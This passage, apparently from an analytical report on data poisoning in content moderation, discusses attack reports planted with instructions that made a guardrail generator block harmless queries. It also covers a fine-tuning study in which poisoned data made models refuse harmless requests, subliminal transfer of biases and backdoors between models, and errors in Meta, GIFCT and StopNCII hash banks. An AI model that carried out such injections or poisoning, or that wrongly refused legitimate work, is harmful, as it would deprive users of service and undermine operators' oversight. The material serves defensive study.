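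The second defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign 70B, a Llama model trained to resist embedded instructions. Huang and colleagues reran the whole pipeline with the attack on professional law. The share of harmless law questions that the guardrail blocked fell from 98% to 0%, because the new generator did not follow the injected instructions.

This defence completely stopped one attack, but Huang and colleagues caution against relying on it. They wrote their injections by hand and didn't adapt them to the defence. Other researchers have broken SecAlign and several screening models with tailored attacks, so the results are a lower limit on what a determined attacker could do. Huang and colleagues believe that automated methods will find a working injection for any generator. Their evidence doesn't establish this, but an operator would be unwise to assume the opposite. Huang and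 colleagues also tried attacks on product names that used no injected instructions, and these worked less well. A generator that ignores injected instructions therefore blocks the most effective type of attack, but not necessarily all others.

A hardened generator may also write worse variants. Huang and colleagues expect this of a specialised paraphrasing model, which would be less exposed to injections than the leading general models. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the success rate of attacks fell by about 40% from the weakest generator to the strongest, though not steadily, and the number of variants had a much larger effect. Their main results came from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the same size as SecAlign, so an operator who switched to SecAlign might not lose much quality. *Rapid Poison* argues that such a pipeline can't combine fast adaptation, good performance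 on new material and resistance to manipulated data. The SecAlign result suggests that these goals conflict less than the paper claims, but the test has not yet been repeated with an adaptive attacker.

The operator could also check the generator's output by running each variant through the judge that already confirms whether a report works as an attack. An ordinary question about contract law would fail, and the pipeline would drop it. The check would require one more model call for every variant and would also remove clumsy but genuine attacks. A clever injection might get past the judge as well, though it would first have to remain intact after the generator's rewriting. Huang and colleagues evaluated two other defences but not this one, so we can only guess at its value.

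### The earlier fine-tuning study

An earlier study also used a small number of bad examples to make a model refuse harmless requests, but its attacker had much more access. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, fine-tuned OpenAI's chat models on harmless requests paired with refusals. With 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless test requests.

Zhang and colleagues' attacker, who used 20 examples, had more control over the training data than Huang and colleagues' attacker, who used 18 reports. The first wrote the fine-tuning data, including the requests and the refusals the model was to learn, and might be an insider, a dishonest fine-tuning service or someone who distributes a corrupted dataset. The second could submit only working jailbreaks, had no control over labels and had to get the material past a judge and through a generator.

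To reach 78%, the attacker also had to insert a particular innocent-looking sentence into other people's requests, because the model had learned to refuse prompts containing it. With 10 poisoned examples but without that sentence, GPT-3.5 refused 57% of requests. The newer GPT-4o refused only 12.5% with the sentence and 2.3% without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's better reasoning may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

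The target also differed, because Zhang and colleagues changed the chat model's own refusals, which affect only the people who use that copy of the model. A separate guardrail can screen traffic for many customers and several models, so one poisoned update can reach all of them.

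## Examples written by a language model in Constitutional Classifiers

The generator in Rapid Response processes attack reports from strangers, so poisoned instructions can reach it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start instead from rules the company writes. A language model turns those rules into most of the training examples, so the guardrail's mistakes depend heavily on what that model writes badly or leaves out.

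### From written rules to a trained classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the rules a constitution, which has one list of content to block and another of content to allow. In a version aimed at chemical weapons, the blocked list includes obtaining restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes high-school chemistry, common medications and the safe storage of household products. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical-weapons risks.

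The generator, a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, writes queries for each category on the lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. It still sometimes refuses, so another model filters out the refusals. Further steps create variants of the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, and each variant keeps the label of its original.

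Anthropic adds a pool of ordinary harmless text, collected from contractors rather than from customers' conversations, and fine-tunes two classifiers on the whole set. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

### Over-blocking from the prototype onwards

Anthropic built the prototype for a contest in which it invited 405 people to break the guardrail. The researchers prioritized robustness, and the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. They then expanded the list of allowed content, generated more examples and variants, and recalibrated the blocking thresholds.

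| Version | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Improved method, same subjects | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% refused |
| Improved method, chemical weapons only | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | One month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% refused |

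The third result amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The researchers changed the examples and the thresholds together, so the fall from 44% doesn't show how much the better examples contributed.

In a separate, clearer test, Sharma and colleagues trained a classifier without the generated harmless examples but kept the contractors' pool. Including the generated examples improved robustness by over 40%, probably because high scores on harmless queries force the operator to raise the threshold, as they could in Rapid Response. If so, a shortage of harmless examples can cause blind spots as well as over-blocking.

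The last row comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They ran the new system in "shadow" on real traffic, recording its verdicts without affecting users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* also lists a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation in its own comparison, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. Much of the redesign also had little to do with examples. A detector that uses little compute now screens every conversation by reading Claude's internal activity and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

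The rates for chemistry were much higher than these averages. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% of queries in addition to those that Claude itself refused, about nine times the increase on general traffic. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of the much harder ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes came partly from the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry rather than from a gap in the examples.

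### What the generator leaves out

A language model asked for harmless questions can easily produce many that no guardrail would block. If few of them mention malware, the classifier can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of harm and block a security analyst who asks how to remove malware, even though nobody poisoned the examples.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from the company Astroware AI, attributes over-blocking largely to the lack of these borderline examples. HaloGuard is an openly available guardrail that follows Anthropic's method and screens only users' prompts. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful one, the generator also writes harmless "twins" that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the purpose. A request about committing arson might have a twin about fire investigation. Each twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as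 law, history or journalism, and the software that assembles the bank reports an error if a twin is missing. Of the 1.26 million entries, 35% are harmful, 48% are borderline but harmless, and 17% are everyday requests.

Borderline examples help only if their labels are right. Sharma and colleagues left one batch of machine-written attacks and "benign" queries out of their chemical-weapons classifier because the benign queries were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the data noisy. They advised keeping benign queries away from the boundary with those categories. A year later, Anthropic suggested creating targeted examples to teach classifiers exactly where that boundary lies. HaloGuard's developers tried to make this safe with automated checks that reject or rewrite a harmful example's benign twin if it contains usable harmful detail.

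Repeated phrasing is another source of skew. Machine-written prompts tend to be grammatical, explicit and alike, while real users type fragments and misspell words. A classifier may learn the generator's style along with the rule, especially if harmful and harmless examples differ in style. HaloGuard's generator therefore imitates real prompts and writes each harmful prompt and its harmless twin together, in the same style. The developers also apply jailbreak wrappers, such as role-play, to both prompts, so a wrapper alone doesn't reveal the label.

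#### Languages and dialects

An early version of HaloGuard had a severe language skew. Its developers had translated only the harmful examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. To correct this, the developers translated harmful prompts and their harmless twins into 46 languages.

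Translation introduced further problems. Models tended to turn slang into formal prose, so the developers made the translating model name each prompt's tone first. An English keyword filter missed a Swahili refusal, which entered the bank labeled "harmless". In a trial with Amharic, the model that checked translations rejected 29 of 30 harmful examples that other checks had found accurate. The developers turned that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which leaves less oversight in languages where models are already weak. Mixed speech such as Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English, remains only partly covered.

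#### Measured results

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best rival tested. Its false positive rate was 4.3% and its false negative rate was 9.5%. The developers reviewed a sample of its errors against their own constitution and found that only 3% of the false positives were mistakes in the benchmarks, so nearly all of the over-blocking was real.

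The benchmark results compare HaloGuard with other guardrails, not with a version trained without twins, so they can't show how much the twins helped. Membrane provides better evidence, since adding harmless counterparts sharply reduced its false refusals.

The results in other languages were much worse.

| Language group | Harmless prompts blocked, 0.8B model | Harmless prompts blocked, 4B model |
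|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* presents these results as coming from an internal test, but the overall averages match the group rates weighted by the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a public test. Hindi is the only Indic language in that test and Thai the only Southeast Asian one, so the two worst rates probably describe Hindi and Thai alone. The report compares every group with the 4.3% from the English benchmarks, which makes the damage look widespread. Most groups do about as well as the English figure in the same table, and the failure is concentrated in two groups.

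The developers attribute that failure to thin coverage, saying that these two groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples. Their figures contradict this. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic entries and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian ones, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean ones. Translation quality seems a likelier cause, though the report includes no test of this. Whatever the cause, equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples would not by themselves have guaranteed equal treatment.

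### A compromised or biased generator

The easiest way to misuse a generator is to change its instructions. HaloGuard averages about 430 entries per subcategory, so an insider who moved one subcategory from "allow" to "block" could mislabel several hundred entries, or 0.03% of the bank, with a single edit. A poisoned attack report can also corrupt a generator's output, as happened in the tests on Rapid Response. Both methods leave some trace in the rules, the reports or the examples.

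A bias inside the generator could be harder to find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

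Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but mostly did not find it between unrelated models. Their theoretical explanation is that if two models start from the same parameters, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its parameters towards the other's, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait.

Later researchers disagree about how far this condition holds. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests on small models and compared each student with control students whose teacher had no bias. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and their median rise was 35.3 percentage points. When the two shared neither their starting parameters nor the order of their training data, 19% did,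 and the median rise was 0.8 points, though a few rises were large, up to 61.1 points.

Larger models have shown less evidence of transfer between families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found none between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) can pass between copies of a model, but that a letter-counting skill did not pass from a Qwen teacher to a Nemotron student.

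The training method may matter too. Nief and colleagues saw the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and the effect often vanished when the student's standing instructions changed. However, Tang and colleagues found it with full fine-tuning of a model with 160 million parameters.

Number sequences are also a poor substitute for a guardrail's examples, which are ordinary sentences. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that natural language can transfer a trait between different model designs where numbers mostly failed. The experiment most similar to a biased generator is in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), where neutral-looking stories and code passed targeted social biases to a student model. The effect's strength depended on how compatible the teacher and student were.

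Nobody appears to have shown subliminal learning through a guardrail's example bank. A classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can't express a love of cats, but a prejudice against a religious group could change how it scores that group's messages. The shared-model condition could plausibly be met, because a company may use one family of models both to write the examples and to build the classifier. Anthropic trained its chemical-weapons classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, though Sharma and colleagues don't identify the model that generated the examples. HaloGuard is built on Qwen3.5, and larger Qwen models translated some of its examples. Neither case is evidence that a trait was transferred.

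A biased generator can also skew the classifier much more simply, by writing more harmful examples and fewer harmless ones about the group it is biased against. The classifier will then learn to associate that group with the harmful label through ordinary training. An operator can detect this by counting how often each group appears under each label.

### Checks on generated entries

Human reviewers who read a random sample can find wrong labels, refusals and garbled translations, but the sample won't show them which examples are missing. As in CaseLaw, random sampling can also miss a concentrated error. If all 430 entries in one HaloGuard subcategory had the wrong label, a sample of 1,000 from the whole bank would miss them about 71% of the time. Reading one entry from each of the 2,940 subcategories would always include one of them. Reviewers need to know the languages used in the examples,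 and even then they would probably miss a subliminal signal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) says such data shows little or no trace of the bias to a human reader or a language-model judge.

Using several unrelated generators addresses that weakness more directly, since subliminal transfer is usually much weaker between different base models. HaloGuard's developers used four models for translation but assigned each group of languages to one of them, so a fault in one model could still skew every example in a language. Having at least two models write examples for every rule and language, then comparing the results, would be safer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a method that trains on several datasets for the same task and keeps a trait from showing when only a minority of them carry it, though it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait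 from any one dataset. Extra generators also wouldn't correct a flaw they all share, such as poor Yoruba.

Tests on real harmless traffic are the best check on over-blocking because they don't depend on the generator. But an average can hide severe over-blocking of a small group, as with the narrow attacks on Rapid Response, so an operator needs separate samples for each language and for sensitive subjects such as chemistry. Harmless traffic can't reveal blind spots, so the operator also needs harmful test prompts that the generator didn't write.

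People can practically read the messages blocked in a shadow run, since a rate of 0.05% would produce about 500 per million. The wrongly blocked ones would show which harmless subjects the constitution had left out. The operator could then add those subjects to the allowed list, generate new examples and retrain. Sharma and colleagues reported that this kind of loop reduced false positives in preliminary experiments.

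## The Colombian police cartoon in Meta's image bank

Appeals on Facebook and Instagram reveal over-blocking only after Meta has removed the posts, whereas a shadow run can reveal it without affecting users. In 2022, users won 210 appeals over copies of one political cartoon, yet Meta kept the image in the bank that was causing the removals. A reviewer had added it by mistake, and there is no evidence that anyone planted it, but a planted image would have caused removals in the same way.

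### How the banks work

Meta calls these collections Media Matching Service banks. After reviewers choose an image or video for a bank, software converts it into a hash and looks for matching posts. Each bank belongs to one policy, such as hate speech, or one section of a policy.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on this case in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations don't. *Colombian police cartoon* explains that Meta can set a bank to delete matching posts, cover them with a warning screen, or ignore them because reviewers have already found the image harmless. A bank can check images as users upload them or search posts already on the platform.

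The bank an entry is placed in therefore acts as its label. A harmless picture in a deletion bank causes the system to remove harmless posts that match it, while a harmful picture in an "ignore" bank would let matching posts through. Human reviewers also use some banks for guidance, so they may repeat an earlier reviewer's mistake.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights group, told the Board in a comment on the case that Meta was probably using perceptual hashes in its own bank rather than one shared with other companies. Such a hash still matches after someone adds a watermark or rotates the picture, but overlaid text often prevents a match. A match also gives no information about context, since a photograph of a massacre has the same hash in a post celebrating the killers as in a news report. The group wanted automatic removal only for material that breaks the rules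 in every context, with a moderator checking everything else.

### From the post to the ruling

In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the National Police and showed three officers with batons beating and kicking a person on the ground. The caption read "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

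A reviewer later added the image by mistake to a bank for criminal organisations, a section of Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the comment, Meta's software matched it to the bank and removed it. The comment had three views, and no user had reported it. The ruling gives no date for the addition, but the removals set off an internal alert at about the same time, so the addition or the search of old posts was probably recent.

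The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but changed its reason to a violation of its rules on violence and incitement. The user then took the case to the Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the cartoon again, found that it broke neither policy, and restored the comment about a month after removing it. Meta also restored the other copies that were still down and cancelled the penalties on their owners' accounts. In September 2022, the Board formally overturned the original removal.

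Users appealed 215 removals of the image and won 210 of those appeals. The user who went to the Board was presumably among the five who lost. Had that appeal succeeded, Meta would have restored the comment and the case would not have reached the Board. The 210 successful appeals had not been enough to make Meta correct the image's entry in the bank, and it did so only because this failed appeal led to a Board case.

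### Why three safeguards failed

#### Agreement between two reviewers

For this policy, two reviewers have to agree before an image enters a bank. Meta attributed the entry to "a human reviewer", and the ruling doesn't explain how the image got past the second reviewer.

Two reviewers can make the same mistake, as can the two memory checks in *HEAMS*. Both reviewers could mistake a crest with armed men on it for a gang's emblem, especially if neither knew the Colombian police crest. The two-reviewer rule protects better against one corrupt reviewer, who would need an accomplice or a careless colleague, than against an image that misleads honest people.

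#### Alerts

Meta had two relevant alerts on this bank, one for entries that were going viral and one for entries whose removals users often appealed successfully. The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's comment.

A month later, Meta still hadn't reviewed the entry, which remained active. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for deciding if the image broke the rules, and Meta gave no date by which it would have acted. The alert worked, but apparently nobody had to respond to it by a deadline.

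#### Individual appeals

In an appeal, a reviewer judges one post. If the user wins, Meta restores that post, but the hash is a separate record and stays in the bank. The next person to upload the cartoon has it removed too and must file their own appeal. Meta can therefore reverse nearly every removal that users appeal while leaving the bank entry that caused those removals in place.

The Center for Democracy & Technology worried that moderators who knew about a match would be more inclined to confirm it. The 98% success rate of appeals suggests that this was not the main problem here. The group also proposed letting moderators challenge an entry and letting users appeal the entry itself, which would have addressed the actual fault. Users could appeal an entry only if Meta told them that a bank match had caused the removal.

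### Appeals as evidence about an entry

Far fewer than 210 successful appeals would have justified checking the entry again. If reviewers wrongly clear a forbidden image in 10% of appeals, and their mistakes are independent, three out of three appeals would succeed only once in 1,000 times. The 10% is invented, but a handful of successes would justify a check even if the error rate were much higher.

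A high rate of successful appeals doesn't always mean that the entry is wrong. If journalists keep winning appeals over a genuine terrorist image, it may be better to keep the image in a bank but send matches to a moderator instead of deleting them. Counting only successful appeals makes the signal harder to manipulate, because a group that wants a correct entry removed has to persuade reviewers and can't just flood Meta with complaints.

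Appeals are weakest as evidence when few people make them. Users may not notice the removal of an old comment that had three views. The Board couldn't report what share of users appealed over the cartoon, because Meta barred it from publishing the total number of removals. Meta said the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

Meta was already using appeals to correct another part of its moderation, the AI that detects hate speech. Guy Rosen (2022), then Meta's vice president of integrity, reported in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* that data from past appeals had helped to improve this AI. He said hate speech removals on Facebook fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million in a quarter because the AI had become more accurate.

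### What a planted entry could do

Meta's software could not distinguish an entry added by mistake from one planted deliberately. Overturning a unanimous vote in CaseLaw takes nine cases, but a single entry in a deletion bank can remove every copy of an image, including copies posted years earlier. The wrongful removals can also lead to penalties on the accounts of everyone who shared the image.

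Political images are an obvious target for manipulation. The Center for Democracy & Technology asked whether the Colombian government had played a part in banking the cartoon, citing reports that the country's police had asked platforms to take down content from dissident groups. The ruling mentions only a reviewer's mistake, so there is no reason to blame the government in this case. The group's broader concern still applies, because if a reviewer accepts an official's request to remove one post and also banks the image, the image itself is banned.

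The cartoon was popular enough to produce 215 appeals and set off an alert. An attacker could instead choose a picture that matters to only a few dozen people, such as a poster for a local demonstration, and might never set off an alert. The damage would be smaller but could last much longer.

### Three recommendations and Meta's response

| The Board's recommendation | Meta's first response | Latest status |
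|---|---|---|
| Reassess entries that lead to many appeals and many successful ones | Accepted in part | Meta declared it complete in November 2023 |
| Limit the time between flagging a wrong entry and removing it | Accepted in part, with separate standards for each bank | Meta declared it complete in March 2026 |
| Publish error rates for wrongly banked content under each policy | Declined | No further updates |

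In its first response, Meta described several tools based on appeals. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, when an alert flags a cluster of posts with many appeals, staff review the cluster, remove any wrong entries from the deletion banks, and move harmless images to an "ignore" bank to prevent further removals. For some established banks, Meta pulls out entries with high appeal rates within 48 hours for possible review.

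Some teams also had an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on a cluster after a few successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. For the cartoon, that ratio was 42 to 1. The circuit breaker would suit this kind of error because it stops removals before anyone has reviewed the entry.

Meta was also in the early stages of testing a "hygiene sweep", which would use appeals to find patterns in the causes of wrongful matches. This could reveal, for example, that one team keeps adding satire to the bank. Meta did not mention the sweep in its November 2023 and March 2026 updates on the case, so it is unclear whether the company adopted it widely.

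Meta (2023) based its claim to have completed the first recommendation mainly on a new working group, which advises teams on managing their banks and writes standard guidelines. The Board had asked Meta to go further by telling it which appeal rates trigger a review and confirming publicly that such reviews were active for every bank of forbidden content. In its update, Meta promises a standard approach only "where applicable", which falls short of that confirmation.

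Meta did not complete the second recommendation until the second half of 2025, when it gave the Board its finished guidance in confidence. If a banked image now produces a high volume of matches, Meta pauses enforcement while someone reviews it. If the review misses its target time, Meta suspends enforcement on that image permanently. This rule would have turned off the cartoon's entry, which stayed active in 2022 because an alert was neglected.

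This is a clear improvement for wrongly banked images, but a real terrorist video can also produce many matches, and a late review would then end enforcement just when many people were sharing it. Meta would need to review the most dangerous material first, and it hasn't said publicly whether it does. The new trigger also depends on volume, so it does little about a wrong entry that matches only a few posts. Meta hasn't published the volume that triggers a pause or the target time for a review.

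In June 2025, the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* called for similar protection for Meta's lists of symbols linked to banned groups and ideologies. Some of these symbols also have innocent uses. Meta told the Board that it had not completed a systematic audit of two of its three lists. The Board asked for a system that flags symbols whenever they seem to be causing many wrongful removals. In March 2026, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible and said it would keep using its existing alerts for banks.

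### Unpublished error rates and later mistakes

Meta has never published error rates for individual banks or for the policies they enforce. It declined to do so, arguing that the figures would confuse people without more context because a later step in moderation may correct a bank's error. The cartoon shows the limits of this argument, since the entry could still remove the next copy even after later steps had restored 210 posts. A count of overturned removals for each entry would have exposed the fault, and Meta's alert evidently relied on something similar.

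Meta now reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). Even for 100 billion items, that limit would allow up to 100 million wrongful removals, so the figure can't help anyone outside Meta find a bad entry in the image bank.

At least one later bank error was much larger than the one involving the cartoon. In the third quarter of 2022, the same quarter as the Board's ruling, Meta wrongly added harmless videos to its banks. Terrorism removals rose from 13.5 million to 16.7 million on Facebook and from 1.9 million to 2.2 million on Instagram, and Rosen attributed both increases to these videos. If other terrorism removals stayed level, Meta mistakenly removed about 3.5 million items, all of which it eventually restored. Earlier that year, Meta had restored more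 than 413,000 items after a bug in its matching technology, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology. Correcting the bank's entries would not have prevented that error, because the fault was in the software.

No confirmed bank error from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025, but didn't say whether the bug affected a bank.

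Error rates for wrong entries would also not reveal missing ones. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) contrasts two sexual deepfakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to its bank because of media reports. The Indian image had no such coverage, and Meta added it only after the Board asked. The bank became skewed towards victims whom journalists write about, without any attacker interfering. Most victims are private individuals, who have to find and report each copy themselves.

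## Terrorism and intimate-image hash lists shared between companies

Meta could correct the Colombian cartoon's entry because it owned the bank and could look at the image. When companies share a hash list, the company that blocks a post may never have seen the image behind the entry. Technology companies add hashes of terrorist material to one such list, and members of the public add hashes of their own intimate images to another.

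### From one company's moderators to another's

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It is now an independent non-profit. Its hash-sharing database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). These hashes represent about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Each item has about six hashes on average, since people keep uploading slightly different versions of the same footage.

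GIFCT had 39 members by then. It names 23 companies and platforms that use the database or are connecting to it, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord and Dropbox, though some of the 23 share an owner. A member must sign an information-sharing agreement before getting access, and governments have no access.

An entry usually starts when a member company's staff judge a post to be terrorist or violent extremist material. The company computes the hash, labels it and submits it. The material has to meet GIFCT's inclusion criteria, which cover groups on a United Nations sanctions list, attackers' own footage and manifestos, and certain kinds of behaviour. GIFCT can also create hashes itself, but GIFCT (2022) acknowledges that it can't check a member's hash against the criteria because it has no access to the original material. Most new entries therefore depend only on the contributing company's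 judgement.

When someone uploads a file to another member's platform, that platform computes a hash and looks for a match. GIFCT says that a match sends the post to a human reviewer, who confirms it and then applies the platform's own rules, and that adding a hash never causes an automatic removal on another member's service. This review is GIFCT's main safeguard against false entries. It is a good one where it actually happens, because the reviewer sees the uploaded picture and doesn't have to trust the hash. But GIFCT also says it does not dictate how members use the hashes, so human review appears to be normal practice rather than a condition of access.

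Reviewers also see the contributor's labels, many of which require judgement to assign. About 92% of the hashes are labelled by type of behaviour, and 76% of those are labelled as glorification of terrorist acts. Whether a clip glorifies an attack can depend on who posts it and what they write beside it, which the hash does not record.

### How often GIFCT's entries are wrong

The closest thing to an error rate comes from a feedback tool that lets members agree or disagree with one another's entries. In 2022, 34,014 hashes had feedback from someone other than the original contributor. The feedback supported 94% of these entries and indicated that the other 6%, about 2,040 hashes, didn't meet the criteria. GIFCT attributed many of these disagreements to differences between companies' policies.

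GIFCT also expressed the 6% as 0.097% of the whole database, which is misleadingly low because it counts every unreviewed hash as correct. Applying the 6% to the whole database would also be wrong, because members choose which hashes to comment on, probably because something looked odd. GIFCT warns against extrapolating. By the end of 2025, members had still given feedback on only about 2% of hashes, so the contributor's opinion is the only one on record for the rest.

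Several members also rechecked random samples of their own entries in 2022. They reported no significant quality errors, a very small number of wrong labels, and even fewer entries that should not have been in the database. GIFCT's account gives no sample sizes or percentages, and the companies were assessing their own work. Mistakes were slightly more common among hashes that another member had commented on, which suggests the feedback tool finds errors.

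One definite error came to light separately that year, when a company questioned two hashes. The member that had added them rechecked the original, found a music video with nothing violent, graphic or explicit in it, and removed both hashes. There is no sign that anyone had planted them, and GIFCT describes its other corrections as involving borderline judgements and policy changes.

The same review showed that entries become harder to check over time. Companies delete banned material when their retention period ends, partly to comply with privacy law, but GIFCT's policy is generally to keep the hash. After that, nobody can check what the hash represents unless a matching post appears. The member that contributed the music video found other hashes whose originals it no longer had and deleted those hashes as a precaution, but GIFCT leaves that choice to each member. X, a founding member when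 it was called Twitter, left GIFCT in 2025, so if any of its entries remain, it may not be available to answer questions about the originals.

Large changes in the database can also be hard for outsiders to interpret. In June 2022, GIFCT let members share hashes of a video that attackers had released of a killing in Udaipur, India. By December, about 216,000 hashes had the Udaipur label, or 10.27% of the 2.1 million in the database. At the end of 2025, only 119,764 had that label, so members seem to have removed or relabelled more than 90,000 hashes for a single incident. GIFCT (2025) says that members had been removing hashes they no longer needed, so most of these may have been redundant rather than wrong.

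### From a victim's phone to a platform

StopNCII deals with non-consensual intimate images, which are nude or sexual pictures shared without the consent of the person shown. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, developed StopNCII with Meta and runs it. By November 2025 it was protecting 2 million images, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and had handled over 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). The announcement doesn't include the number of uploads that had matched a hash or the number of matches that were wrong.

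The person selects a picture on their own phone or computer, where the software computes its hash. Only the hash leaves the device, according to *How StopNCII.org Works*. The person receives a case number to use with a PIN. StopNCII adds the hash to its bank and sends it to the participating platforms, and later to any new platform that joins.

StopNCII's *FAQ* requires an image to be intimate and to show the person submitting it, who must have access to it and have been over 18 at the time. On the *Create Your Case* form, the submitter declares that they are the person shown and were over 18. StopNCII doesn't have the picture to check either statement against. It doesn't ask for a name, and an email address is optional. It keeps IP addresses for up to 30 days but doesn't link them to cases.

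The *FAQ* gives two accounts of what happens after a match. According to one answer, the platform removes the image. According to several others, the platform first reviews the image and then acts if the image breaks its rules. SWGfL also says that a matching image goes to moderation under the partner's policy, so review before action is probably the intended procedure. The *FAQ* doesn't say whether every partner follows it.

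StopNCII uses the perceptual hashes PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs. It uses MD5 for videos, an ordinary hash that matches only identical files. A wrong video entry would therefore do less damage than a wrong photograph entry, but a correct video entry also protects the victim less, because trimming the clip is enough to avoid a match.

| | GIFCT's database | StopNCII |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | Member companies and GIFCT | Adults who declare that they are the person shown |
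| Who sees the original first | The contributing company | Only the submitter |
| Who receives the hash | Members that have signed an agreement | Partner platforms, including those that join later |
| Intended response to a match | Human review under the platform's own rules | Review under the platform's own rules |
| Who can withdraw the entry | The contributing company | The submitter, with a case number and PIN |

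Withdrawing a StopNCII case removes its hashes from the bank, but platforms that already have them reserve the right to keep enforcing their policies. Someone who loses the PIN can't withdraw the case. StopNCII says it can't remove hashes on request and won't answer emails asking it to. If someone submits another person's lawful photograph, the photograph's owner has no case number and would have to appeal to each platform that blocks it.

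### Why the image stays on the phone

These rules make sense given who uses the service. Many victims would not send the picture to another organisation, and SWGfL says that not having to upload it removes "a major barrier to seeking help". Storing 2 million intimate pictures centrally would also risk a terrible data breach. GIFCT also has a reason not to pool originals, because possessing or passing on terrorist material can be illegal.

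By contrast, assessors at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that maintains a hash list of child sexual abuse images, look at every image and grade it, and a separate team checks their assessments, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. The assessors reviewed 514,831 images and videos in 2025. A harmless photograph could enter the list only if trained staff misjudged it. This method requires people to spend their days looking at such images, and StopNCII could adopt it only by asking victims to upload their intimate images.

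Instead, StopNCII relies on the platform to look at the picture when somebody posts it. If someone had submitted a poster for a demonstration, the moderator would see that it wasn't an intimate picture and dismiss the match. A false entry is much harder to spot when the picture is intimate but lawful. Suppose an adult performer publishes her own photographs and a hostile acquaintance submits them to StopNCII. The moderator sees a nude picture that matches the list and cannot tell from the image that the performer consented to its publication and never made the complaint.

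Honest users can cause the same difficulty. StopNCII lets anyone who appears in an intimate image submit it, even if others appear in it, so one person might withdraw consent while another wants the picture to stay up. Platform review therefore protects political speech considerably better than it protects lawful sexual material.

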